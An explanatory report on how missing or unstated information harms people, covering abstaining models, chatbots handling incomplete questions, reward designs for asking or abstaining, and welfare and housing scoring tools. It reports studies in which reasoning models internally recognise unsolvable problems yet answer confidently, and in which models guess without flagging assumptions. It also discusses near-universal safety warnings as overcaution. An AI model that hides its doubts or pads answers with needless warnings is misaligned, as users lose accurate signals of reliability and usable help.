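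Models can abstain at similar rates for different groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict pupils' answers to maths questions and abstain in 20% of cases. The abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. But it was 15% to 18% in younger year groups and 22% to 29% in older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions. These pupils leave a record each time they answer a question, so the study is weak evidence about people who rarely contact a service.

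In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences between outcomes. They tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, with a rare class that made up 3.2% of the training data. When the methods deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rare class. That may be desirable if the rare class is a dangerous condition, but more than half of those cases stayed with the model. In a separate experiment with 226 people, a lopsided mix of deferred cases also made reviewers less accurate.

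#### Proposed repairs

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that considers fairness as well as confidence when deciding whether to abstain. It first looks for groups that may be suffering discrimination, then compares the prediction for each person in those groups with past decisions about similar people. If the prediction looks unfair, the method can withhold or change it, depending on how certain the model was. Users set the overall number of abstentions and the share reserved for unfair predictions.

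*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstaining when confidence is low disproportionately affects small subgroups. Its method abstains only when the data contain enough evidence to rule out both possible predictions for a subgroup. A lack of data alone is therefore not a reason to abstain, which protects small groups from losing predictions that others receive.

Both repairs rely on recorded data, which limits how much they can help hidden people. The people who look most similar to someone with a false zero mostly have true zeros, so a low score for that person appears consistent and fair. Unrecorded harm can't count as evidence against the prediction "no harm". With the second method, the model may also keep making predictions about people with visible gaps when a caseworker's judgement would be better, if only a few people share their pattern of blanks.

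A fair comparison also has to include the people whose cases the model deferred. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) proposes measuring how introducing deferral affects the whole system's performance, not just its accuracy. An agency could do this by randomly deferring some cases close to the threshold, then comparing outcomes for people who got a review and people who didn't. For recorded zeros, it would also have to include people far below the threshold, because a model gives people low scores when their records don't show their needs.

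## Language models and what users leave unsaid

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works from whatever the user has typed, whereas a decision model works from fields that an organisation has filled in or left blank. Because a conversation has no fields, a fact that the user leaves out may not leave a visible gap. If someone never mentions a disability, an abusive partner or thoughts of suicide, their message can look exactly like one from a person with none of these.

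Unlike a benefits model, a chatbot can ask. Suppose a user wants to know how to turn off location sharing on a phone. Most people who ask this probably just want more privacy. But if a violent partner is tracking the user, a sudden stop could alert the partner. A chatbot can respond in four ways:

- Answer as asked: it lists the steps.
- State an assumption: it lists the steps and adds that they suit people who don't mind others noticing the change.
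- Ask a question: it asks whether anyone might react badly when sharing stops.
- Refer the person: it gives the number of a domestic abuse helpline.

A reply can combine several of these. The right choice depends partly on whether the question shows that something is missing. If someone asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram, the dog's weight is obviously missing. The question about location sharing also leaves something out, but it looks complete. Most tests use questions like the one about the dog, so they measure the easier part of the problem.

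### When the question is visibly incomplete

The dog example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. Some questions lack a key fact, while others rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. A reply counted as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for example by asking for the missing fact or pointing out the gap. Another language model graded the replies and agreed with human graders 88% of the time.

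The 20 models tested are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. They did very well on questions about things nobody knows, but almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing patient details. Model size made almost no difference. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made two models more accurate but reduced their abstention by 24% on average. These two models often included doubts in their written reasoning, then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to report this.

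Newer models still often guess when a question is incomplete. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models with downloadable weights 142 factual questions, once in full and once without the main subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The table shows how the models handled the 710 incomplete versions.

| Response | Replies | Share |
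|---|---|---|
| Answered as if the question were complete | 444 | 62.5% |
| Answered, but stated an assumption or noted the gap | 27 | 3.8% |
| Asked for the missing detail or declined | 239 | 33.7% |

When the models did answer, 52% of their answers to incomplete questions were wrong, compared with 39% for complete ones. About three-quarters of all wrong answers contained no hedge, such as "I think" or "might", to warn users. The models hedged wrong guesses about as often as other mistakes.

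Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and kept their reasoning to a minimum, which may have discouraged them from asking questions. The study also used trivia and textbook questions rather than requests for personal advice, and it didn't test any of the leading closed models. Even so, a missing subject is a very obvious gap, and a model that answers without comment when it doesn't know which chief the user means is unlikely to notice a disability the user hasn't mentioned.

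### Asking the right questions

Asking questions helps only if the model chooses useful ones and uses the answers well. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated medical consultations. One program played a patient and answered from a full case record. Another played a doctor's assistant and started with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn, the assistant could ask a question or choose a diagnosis or treatment from a list.

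The option to ask made most models worse. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on exam-style cases.

| Information available to GPT-3.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic details, no questions allowed | 45.6% |
| Basic details, questions allowed | 42.2% |
| Basic details, questions allowed, with a separate confidence check | 50.2% |
| Full record from the start | 55.8% |

In most cases the models asked no questions. When they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked for facts that weren't in the record, and these unhelpful exchanges lowered their accuracy. The confidence check made GPT-3.5 explain what information it had and rate its confidence on a five-point scale before each decision. With this check, the model asked more questions and recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to missing information.

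Two years later, models were better at this but still stopped too early. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to long-term treatment, and the models had to request test results one at a time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%.

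In the first two rounds, the models obtained about 57% of the available information. In the last round they obtained 26%, often failing to obtain genetic results that affect the choice of treatment. Models that gathered more information tended to score higher, although stronger models may be better at both. Early mistakes also tended to persist. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 were still not fully right in the last round. Some models did much better, including Claude Opus 4.5, which corrected all six of its early errors.

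Asking for missing information is easier in these tests than in real life. The simulated patient always replies, and results come from a hospital file rather than from a person who might withhold them out of fear. A person in crisis may ignore the question, give a false answer or close the chat.

Tests with open-ended replies can give credit for more than the final diagnosis. *Medmarks* (2026) describes HealthBench, a 2025 set of health conversations in which graders mark the model's replies against 48,562 criteria. One of its seven themes tests whether a model notices that key information is missing and asks for the most useful details. A subset of 3,671 examples uses 34 criteria that several physicians validated, including some on emergency referrals. Most of the conversations are synthetic, and a grader can expect a referral only if the conversation contains a sign of danger.

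A simple instruction seems to help on tests of this kind. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt instructing a model to identify missing facts that could change the answer, ask focused questions when needed, and otherwise give advice with its assumptions stated. The prompt also forbids inventing facts about the patient. All four models tested scored higher with this prompt on HealthBench Professional, a related test, even after an adjustment for longer answers. This result looks better than Li and colleagues', probably in part because the prompt encourages models to give useful advice while asking questions, and because answers can earn credit on the test for more than picking the right option.

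*How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026), a review, found that other health tests rarely check how models handle missing data. It gives the example of a user who asks how much they sleep on average. A good test would check whether the model first looks for sleep data and, if there is none, explains how to collect it.

### Ranking homeless households from incomplete questionnaires

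Some agencies may want language models to read case files instead of chatting with people. Gaps in the information are then visible again, because a questionnaire can record "No answer". In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used real assessments from St. Louis to test whether models rank homeless households consistently. They ran two small models, one from the Llama family and one from DeepSeek, on their own computers to keep the data private.

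Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households and chose the more vulnerable household in each pair. The researchers combined these choices into a ranking, then repeated the whole process. In the table, agreement is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The AUCs show how well each ranking predicted which households received intensive housing support.

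| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 325 | 698 | 561 |
| Agreement between two Llama rankings | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Agreement between two DeepSeek rankings | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| AUC, official vulnerability score | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| AUC, Llama rankings | 0.62 | 0.52 and 0.54 | 0.51 and 0.53 |
| AUC, DeepSeek rankings | 0.52 and 0.51 | 0.51 and 0.54 | 0.54 and 0.51 |

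A household's place in the queue would therefore have depended heavily on which run the agency used. Unanswered questions added to the instability. Among single adults, a missing answer about current living arrangements was among the five most influential entries in both Llama rankings, but it moved people up one ranking and down the other.

The low AUCs are weaker evidence against the models than they might seem, because caseworkers' decisions depend on what housing is available that week, and critics say the official score is biased against some groups and oversimplifies complex needs.

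The prompt also required the model to choose one household from each pair, with no option to abstain. In a related experiment with published case summaries, GPT-4 at first refused on the grounds that it was not qualified to decide, and the researchers repeated the request until it chose. An agency that builds its software this way will not learn which cases the model would have declined to decide.

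*Can LLMs Rank?*, a follow-up by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), compared three small models on the same households and on emergency patients. It measured agreement between runs and counted contradictions within a run, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. Llama had the fewest contradictions in all four datasets, but Qwen had the most stable rankings. More comparisons made rankings more stable but did not make the individual judgements more consistent.

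Larger models may do better on both measures, but consistency alone would not be enough, because a model that always treated "No answer" as "no problem" could score perfectly on both.

### When the question looks complete

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) examined advice that seems safe until the reader knows who asked for it. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. Professionals in both fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

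Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer for safety on a seven-point scale, once without a profile and once with one. Since the answer was the same both times, any difference in ratings came from the profile.

| User | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low vulnerability | about 5 (safe) | 5 to 6 |
| Medium vulnerability, health questions | about 5 | about 4 |
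| High vulnerability | about 5 | about 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

Telling the chatbot more helped only a little. In a second experiment, the question included one, three or five facts from the profile. With more facts, the rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. The models may have made poor use of the five facts, or the remaining gap may come from the other nine facts in each profile, which only the judge had.

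Users seem to have a good idea of which facts matter. When 100 people per topic ranked the facts they would be most likely to share, their top five overlapped with the professionals' top five by an average of 4.5 facts for health questions and 3.75 for money questions. But these were stated intentions about ordinary facts such as income and debt, so they are weak evidence of whether people would volunteer that they are being abused.

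The size of the two-point drop is uncertain because the researchers did not check the judge against human experts. A judge that has just read about someone's debts and illness may mark down any general advice. The direction is more believable, since it was the same for all three models and both subjects. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may ask more questions or add more useful warnings.

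*HelpBench* (2026) found a similar problem in advice about privacy, safety and security, which includes the question about location sharing. Leading models gave good advice overall, but one in ten answers contained something potentially problematic or harmful, often because the model did not consider the user's circumstances. The paper leaves open the question of when users need one complete answer and when they need a conversation that draws out the critical facts.

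### Why models guess, and how training can change it

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because training and testing reward guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

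*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Human feedback can also discourage models from expressing uncertainty, because people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change how the main tests are scored instead of adding more tests for false statements.

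#### One method, step by step

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, change the reward during training. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The method works as follows:

1. A language model splits a solvable maths or logic problem into background, conditions and question, and maps how each condition leads to the answer.
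2. The researchers' software removes or alters a condition that the solution needs and records what is now missing.
3. A model rewrites the problem so that it reads naturally, and a filter discards any version that still has an answer. The filter agreed with human experts on 93% of 556 test cases.
4. The model in training works through a mixture of problems, about 30% of which have a missing condition.
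5. A classifier sorts each reply to an incomplete problem into one of five types, and each type earns a fixed reward.
6. Training adjusts the model to make replies with higher rewards more likely.

Suppose the problem is "Mia buys six apples. How much does she pay?" The rewards would be:

| Type of reply | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | "What does one apple cost?" | 1.0 |
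| Gives a conditional answer | "Six times the price of one apple" | 0.6 |
| Declines to answer | "There isn't enough information" | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | "If apples cost $1 each, $6" | −0.3 |
| Invents the fact silently | "$6" | −1.0 |

Tong and colleagues tested the method on 274 incomplete problems that people had checked. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

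| Training | Score on incomplete problems | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 83.7% |
| Rewards for correct answers only | 8.7 | 93.9% |
| Rewards for correct answers and "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% |
| Five-level rewards | 51.7 | 91.5% |

The second row supports the argument of Kalai and colleagues, because rewarding only correct answers made the model better at maths and worse at handling missing facts. The five-level reward raised the score on incomplete problems to over twice its starting level but slightly reduced accuracy. It beat simply rewarding "I don't know" by only 3 points here, but by nearly 8 in a larger version of the model. The test used the same five categories as the training, which favours the method. The model learned early in training to decline, but took longer to learn the more useful habits of asking and giving conditional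 answers.

#### Why these rewards don't suit hidden danger

The order of the rewards makes sense for maths but less sense for advice. Stating an assumption earns a negative score, although it may be the kindest response to someone who needs help now and might not reply to a question. Asking a question always earns the highest score, even if the question is tiring or intrusive.

A model can also learn to decline too often, so *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) deducts a point when a model says "I don't know" to a question it could have answered. If the question has no answer, saying so earns 0.3 points, and correctly identifying what is missing earns another 0.7. A correct answer to a solvable question earns 1 point.

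These numbers set an implicit threshold. Suppose a model always solves complete questions and can always identify a missing fact. If the chance that something is missing is m, answering earns 1 − m on average and declining earns m − (1 − m), or 2m − 1. Declining is therefore better only when m is above two-thirds. If 3% of the people who ask about location sharing live with a violent partner, that chance alone would never lead a model trained with these rewards to decline, because the rewards don't reflect how much worse one mistake is than another. Deciding when to decline, like deciding when to send a case for review, has to depend on the seriousness of the harm as well as its probability.

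Even with better rewards, developers would lack labels for what real users leave unsaid. Researchers know what is missing from the maths problems because they removed it, but nobody tells a developer that a user was suicidal and didn't mention it, and the user may never return. Developers could write realistic cases with hidden facts, as Kempermann and colleagues did with their profiles, and reward replies that would be safe for everyone likely to send the message.

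### What developers' rules say

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which it revises often. Under the 2025 versions, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of another question. For simple, low-stakes requests, it should usually make a reasonable assumption and answer, perhaps adding a question. When a request is more ambiguous or a mistake would be serious, it should usually ask first. On medical, legal and financial matters, the model should give useful information, explain its limits and suggest a professional where appropriate.

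Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should treat a user as a reasonably trusted adult member of the public unless there are signs otherwise. It should also imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. If someone's life may be at risk, Claude should always point them to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the company running the chatbot has restricted it to other topics. It should also avoid adding needless caveats, lecturing, or drawing firm conclusions about a user's age from weak evidence.

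Considering everyone who might send a message works well for hidden vulnerability because the model doesn't have to work out which user is in danger. If 30 of every 1,000 people who ask about location sharing have a violent partner, one sentence about the risk of alerting someone can reach all 30 and takes the other 970 a few seconds to read. This works only if the model considers that some users may have a violent partner. The Model Spec's approach has the same limitation, since a model can't weigh the consequences of an assumption it hasn't identified.

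Published rules also describe only how a model is meant to behave. The Model Spec allows answers based on reasonable assumptions, but an assumption helps users only if they know about it. In the tests by Sadi and colleagues, which included an open model from OpenAI, fewer than 6% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned an assumption or a gap.

### Needless questions, wrong guesses and condescension

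If the chatbot asked all 1,000 people about their partner before giving any steps, the 970 who don't need the safety question would face a personal question to get a simple answer. Some of them would give up, and so might some of the 30 who need it.

But people seem to accept questions about their own health. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google. In the first, 8 of 10 participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for several turns before answering. In the largest, 130 people discussed a health question of their own with an ordinary chatbot and with one designed to ask for details. The chatbot designed to ask for details asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. Participants found the questioning chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had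 no clear preference on ease of use or on which they would choose next time.

The studies measured what people liked, not whether the advice was right or improved their health. The largest study also excluded conversations about mental health, where being asked a question can feel most intrusive. The two chatbots also had different screen layouts, so the questions may not fully explain people's preferences.

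Layout mattered a lot. In the second study, the chatbot put its questions within or after long answers, and only 1 of 10 participants replied to them directly. Others missed them or thought they were rhetorical. The final version showed the best answer so far in one column and the questions in another, so nobody had to wait for help. For the location question, a chatbot could similarly give the steps, warn that others may notice the change, and then ask one optional question.

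Guessing what a user has left unsaid is riskier than asking. A model might infer a disability from spelling mistakes or an odd turn of phrase. A wrong guess may insult the user, and a correct one may reveal something the user chose to keep private. Models already fill in some unstated facts from stereotypes. When Sadi and colleagues asked five models to complete sentences about workers, most completions avoided gendered pronouns, but when the models did use "he" or "she" for a nurse, they used "she" 117 times and "he" once.

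A safer approach is to ask about the facts that affect the answer. A chatbot planning a route can ask whether stairs are a problem without asking whether the user is disabled. This works for the same reason as the Washington Group's survey questions, which ask what people find difficult and never mention disability. The question about stairs also helps people with a broken leg or a pram, and nobody has to accept a label to get a useful answer.

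Even a well-worded question about abuse from a chatbot can put the user at risk if a violent partner checks their phone and finds the question or the helpline number that follows it. General safety information is less revealing because it doesn't suggest that the user has disclosed anything.

The complaint about condescension applies most strongly to warnings that appear no matter what the user says. In another test by Sadi and colleagues, 91% of answers to anonymous safety questions, such as why people shouldn't mix bleach and ammonia, contained a warning, compared with 94% when the user claimed to be a physician and 99% when the user claimed to be a patient. Warnings make sense for bleach, but if nearly every answer has one, readers, including the few who need the warnings, may learn to skip them.

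The ratings by Kempermann and colleagues suggest that extra caution does little for users with few problems, since the judge already considered the advice safe for them. Those users can ignore a specific sentence, such as "if someone might be angry that sharing has stopped, plan for that first", more easily than general advice to seek professional help. The specific sentence also gives the person with a violent partner something to act on, even if they never reply.

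## What happens to people a system cannot assess

A housing office or a lender has to decide about a particular person, unlike a chatbot, which can give useful advice without knowing whether the person asking is in danger. If the office's or lender's model does not score someone, it has to handle the case another way. How it does so can matter more to that person than how accurate the model is.

### Where the case goes next

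An agency can handle a case without a score in at least five ways, and each divides the costs differently.

| What happens next | Cost to the person | Cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| The agency refuses | The whole benefit, unless they appeal | Almost none |
| The case joins a queue | Time without help | A backlog |
| The agency asks for documents | Time, travel and sometimes fees, or the whole benefit if they can't reply | Time to check the replies |
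| A caseworker reviews the case | A wait, and often personal questions | Staff time |
| The agency pays first and checks later | A debt if the check goes against them | Money it may not get back |

Homeless people who are difficult to reach are more likely to lose their place on Allegheny County's waiting list for long-term housing. As Cheng, Drayton and colleagues explain in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024), staff try to get an update from each person every 45 days. If they can't reach someone who is not in a shelter or a street outreach programme, they take that person off the list. The rule applies to everyone, but a person who sleeps in a car and has no phone is harder to contact.

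Applicants cannot always supply the documents they are asked for. *Turning noise into signal* (Kuseyri, 2026) describes Amir, a man in Rotterdam who needed emergency surgery and lost his job soon afterwards. He qualified for several benefits, but the application required his wife's citizen service number, which she would not have until the immigration authorities decided her case months later. Officials advised him to apply as a single parent and add her afterwards. The couple did so, but they were very anxious because leaving her out might count as fraud. Amir's obstacle was an application form, but a model that returns incomplete cases for more evidence could put people in the same position.

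Paying people before checking their eligibility moves most of the risk to the agency. If it pays £300 each to 1,000 people it can't assess, and 50 of them turn out not to qualify, it could lose £15,000, while the other 950 avoid a wait. This works better for small payments than for housing, because an agency can't easily move someone out of a flat if a later check finds they don't qualify. It also helps less if the later check requires the same documents the person couldn't provide at the start.

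Models may refer people with thin records to human reviewers much more often than other people, and this can shut them out even if every reviewer makes the right decision. For example, a model might approve 9,000 of 10,000 eligible grant applicants at once and send the other 1,000 to caseworkers. The caseworkers get through 100 cases a week, so the last applicant waits ten weeks. While waiting, 200 of the 1,000 give up or lose contact, and the caseworkers approve everyone else.

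| | Thin records | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Sent to a caseworker | 600 | 400 |
| Lost while waiting | 120 | 80 |
| Share who never get the grant | 12% | 0.9% |

An audit of the agency's decisions would find no mistakes in either group, because nobody refused the 200 people who dropped out.

### Tucker's case for a new category of harm

In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, the economist Catherine Tucker (2025) defines algorithmic exclusion as "failure or harm arising from insufficient input data". She wants the law to recognise it and argues that regulators should take it as seriously as bias.

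Debates about bias mostly concern training, when a model can learn distorted patterns from past cases. Exclusion arises later, when the model has too little data about a new person to assess them. Tucker compares it to a satnav that loses the car's location in a tunnel and can't give directions, even if its map is perfect.

An ordinary fairness audit can miss exclusion entirely. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. The model can score 90 people in the first group and 60 in the second, and the lender approves two-thirds of those with a score in each group. The approval rates among scored applicants are identical, but 60 people in the first group get a loan and only 40 in the second.

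#### The credit file

Tucker's main example is the US credit report. Credit scores have traditionally counted mortgage payments but not rent, so ten years of paying rent on time may not improve a tenant's score. Black households live in 8% of owner-occupied homes and 19% of rented ones, so their housing payments are more likely to be missing from the data. The same is true of poorer households, which are also more likely to rent.

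In 2020 the House of Representatives passed a bill to make credit reports more accurate, but the Senate did not take it up. The bill addressed wrong information in a person's file but not missing information. Tucker suggests that when people ask for an explanation of a credit decision, the agency should also tell them which data it lacked.

She is more cautious about requiring landlords to report rent payments. One company charges tenants $5 a month for the service, small landlords would face extra administration, and a legal duty to report could push up rents. Nobody knows how much reporting would improve the accuracy of scores or reduce racial gaps. It could also lower the scores of tenants who have paid late.

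#### The proposed wording

A US Senate bill from 2023 would require federal agencies that use or oversee AI to have civil rights offices that report on "bias, discrimination, and other harms". Tucker would add "exclusion" to that list and require audits to identify people who lack the data a model needs. She also proposes that the European Union's AI Act define bias to include unjustified exclusion through missing data, and that risk assessments and human oversight cover missing inputs and outputs.

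The proposal does not set out what an organisation should do once it finds that its system excludes people. A lender could comply by publishing the number of people it couldn't score, even if it continued to turn them away.

#### Her answers to objections

One objection is that developers can already fill in missing values. Tucker replies that imputation requires some data about a person, and some people have no entry at all. She adds that many commercial systems do not attempt imputation and return no prediction.

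Another objection is cost. Tucker expects the cost to be modest because software can count every case in which a required input is absent, which makes missing data easier to detect than bias. But this method would miss false zeros, which an audit would count as complete data. People with false zeros fit Tucker's definition, because the missing data can harm them, but most of her remedies would not find them.

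She also accepts that being invisible can protect people. Some systems exist to find people and take something away from them, and she mentions the use of housing data to identify undocumented residents. Her proposal would therefore apply only where a prediction helps the person, and exempt data that people have consciously chosen to withhold. Both limits are hard to apply to welfare benefits. The same fraud model can speed up one claimant's payment and delay another's, and a claimant who hides a mental illness for fear of losing their income has not chosen freely.

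The most difficult objection is that a law against missing predictions would encourage bad ones. A lender could leave no applicant unscored by giving everyone with little credit history the same low score. Tucker answers that a poor prediction can at least be examined, whereas an organisation can avoid checks on quality by making no prediction. This is a good answer if someone later learns whether the prediction was right. But if the lender refuses everyone with the low score, it will never find out who would have repaid. Regulators could reduce the incentive by counting everyone whose required inputs were missing, whether or not the model scored them.

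### When a reviewer knows more than the model

The usual safeguard is to send the case to a person. The best evidence that this can work comes from a software fault at Allegheny County's child protection hotline. Call workers there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. After the score was introduced in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores based on false information.

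De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made up to the end of 2017. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations tended to confirm the workers' judgement, so they were not just being cautious. After an investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

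Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. The tool marked the most serious reports for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. They investigated 66% of all marked reports and 57% of those marked in error.

Unlike the model, the workers had heard the call and could open the county's original records, which still held the correct values. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. The zeros were false only in the data that reached the model, whereas many vulnerable people have a false zero in the original record too. The study also left out the 7.5% of reports for which the tool showed no score, generally because it had too little information. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch a data fault, but weak evidence about how they judge someone with a nearly empty file.

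Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, come closer to that situation. They analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment and saw a risk score for some of them. The workers understood that a family with no history would get a low score. When one report scored 1, they explained the score by saying "there's probably no history". They relied more on the current report, which the model didn't use, and on their knowledge of local services and custody arrangements.

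But the current report was also often incomplete, because the teacher or neighbour who made it didn't know the important details. The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report and were not allowed to put off a decision. Reports that arrived after 5 p.m. had no score, and workers sometimes speculated about what it would have been.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the outcome, and both scores were high. With so few decisions affected, a falsely low score probably did little harm in this county, but the tool also did little good when it was accurate. The transcripts come from one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew researchers were recording them, so other offices may behave differently.

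A reviewer's advantage therefore depends on a source outside the model's data, such as a phone call, a visit, a relative or the original file, and on having time to use it. Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming ‘vulnerable’ claimants* (2026) describes a survey by the Public and Commercial Services Union, which represents more than 40,000 DWP staff. Of the 4,744 respondents, 76.6% said there were not enough staff. One wrote that vulnerable claimants "often get missed or receive inappropriate sanctions". A jobcentre worker reported that staff now handled more cases by phone or by sending people to online services, which worked less well for people with disabilities, poor literacy or no internet access.

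The union is campaigning for more staff, and unhappy members may have been more likely to respond. The department said it keeps workloads and staffing under review. Still, the respondents include staff of the kind who would receive deferred cases, and many of them already lack the time to find out what is missing from a file. The consequences can be serious. At a UK parliamentary hearing on safeguarding vulnerable claimants, the committee's chair said that since 2020 the department had held internal reviews into deaths and serious harms involving more than 240 people. The figure does not show that understaffing caused those deaths and harms.

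### A second assessment for people with little on file

Allegheny County's housing tool uses county records to score homeless people from 1 to 10, a more structured alternative to a caseworker's judgement. People with higher scores get priority for long-term housing. In 2019 about 800 places became available for more than 2,000 eligible households.

Allegheny County expects to have too little data to score about 5% of cases, according to its Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). A quality indicator shows whether the person has at least 90 days of history in the county's data. If they don't, staff use a questionnaire that produces a score on the same scale.

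Cheng and colleagues list three other situations in which staff must use the questionnaire: the person moved to the county within the last 90 days, has not lived there consistently, or is fleeing domestic violence and so may have been unable to use services. The last rule is especially sensible because danger may be the reason a person lacks records. The higher of the two scores counts, so using the questionnaire can't lower a person's priority.

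#### The burden of the questions

Allegheny County introduced its record-based tool partly to spare people an intrusive interview that took about 45 minutes. In early 2020 it held focus groups with 29 people living in shelters. The Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020) summarises their view that the old process was too long and repetitive, which was hardest on older people and those who had experienced trauma.

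The alternative assessment is shorter than the old interview. The developers chose the interview's most predictive questions, dropped 39 that staff didn't want to ask, and had staff reword the rest. But it still covers head injuries, learning disabilities, drugs, time in jail, violence at home and children taken into care. People can refuse to answer, but those with thin records are still asked about experiences that most other applicants no longer have to describe.

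#### Who used it and who got housing

Cheng and colleagues examined 2,219 assessments of Black and White single adults after the tool's launch. Staff used the alternative in 399 of them, or 18%, far more than the county's estimate of 5%, partly because staff also use it for reasons other than sparse data.

The alternative assessment does not seem to have excluded people overall. Judging by the study's figures, about a quarter of those who took it enrolled with a housing provider, compared with about a fifth of those who had only the record-based score. Enrolment brings support and help with finding a home, but does not guarantee one.

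The benefits were uneven, though. White clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to take the alternative assessment, largely because White clients' records contained less information. Among those who took it, 30.0% of White clients and 15.4% of Black clients enrolled. This difference in enrollment was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for eligibility and other factors, and the sample was small.

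Among people who took the alternative assessment, those with enough data in their records had about twice the odds of enrolling as those without, even when their scores and eligibility were the same. One possible reason is that staff lose touch more easily with people who have little contact with services.

#### An accuracy gap after the update

The alternative assessment is fairly accurate for the three harms it was designed to predict. Its AUCs are 0.78 for a psychiatric hospital stay, 0.74 for four or more emergency visits and 0.70 for a jail booking. Its AUC for future homelessness is 0.55, which is little better than guessing.

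The difference between the main tool and the alternative used for people with thin records matters more since the county's latest update. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) explains that future homelessness now makes up half of the main score. The update raised the main tool's AUC for that outcome from 0.54 to 0.68. The alternative has models for the three original harms but none for homelessness, so people with thin records did not benefit from the improvement. A 10 on one assessment may also no longer mean the same as a 10 on the other.

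Among people with both scores, Cheng and colleagues found no correlation between them. This is partly because staff turn to the alternative when they doubt the first score. But it also means someone's place in the queue can depend heavily on whether a worker decides to ask the extra questions. One of the researchers had led the tool's development and so had reason to hope for a better result.

### Collecting more data instead

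If records were more complete, agencies would have fewer people to defer. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, are wary of this remedy but explain its appeal. Most methods for detecting discrimination require data on who belongs to which group. Without it, developers tend to discover a problem only after individuals report it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many US states and local authorities failed to record patients' race, which hid the greater danger to Black, Indigenous and Latino people until the data improved.

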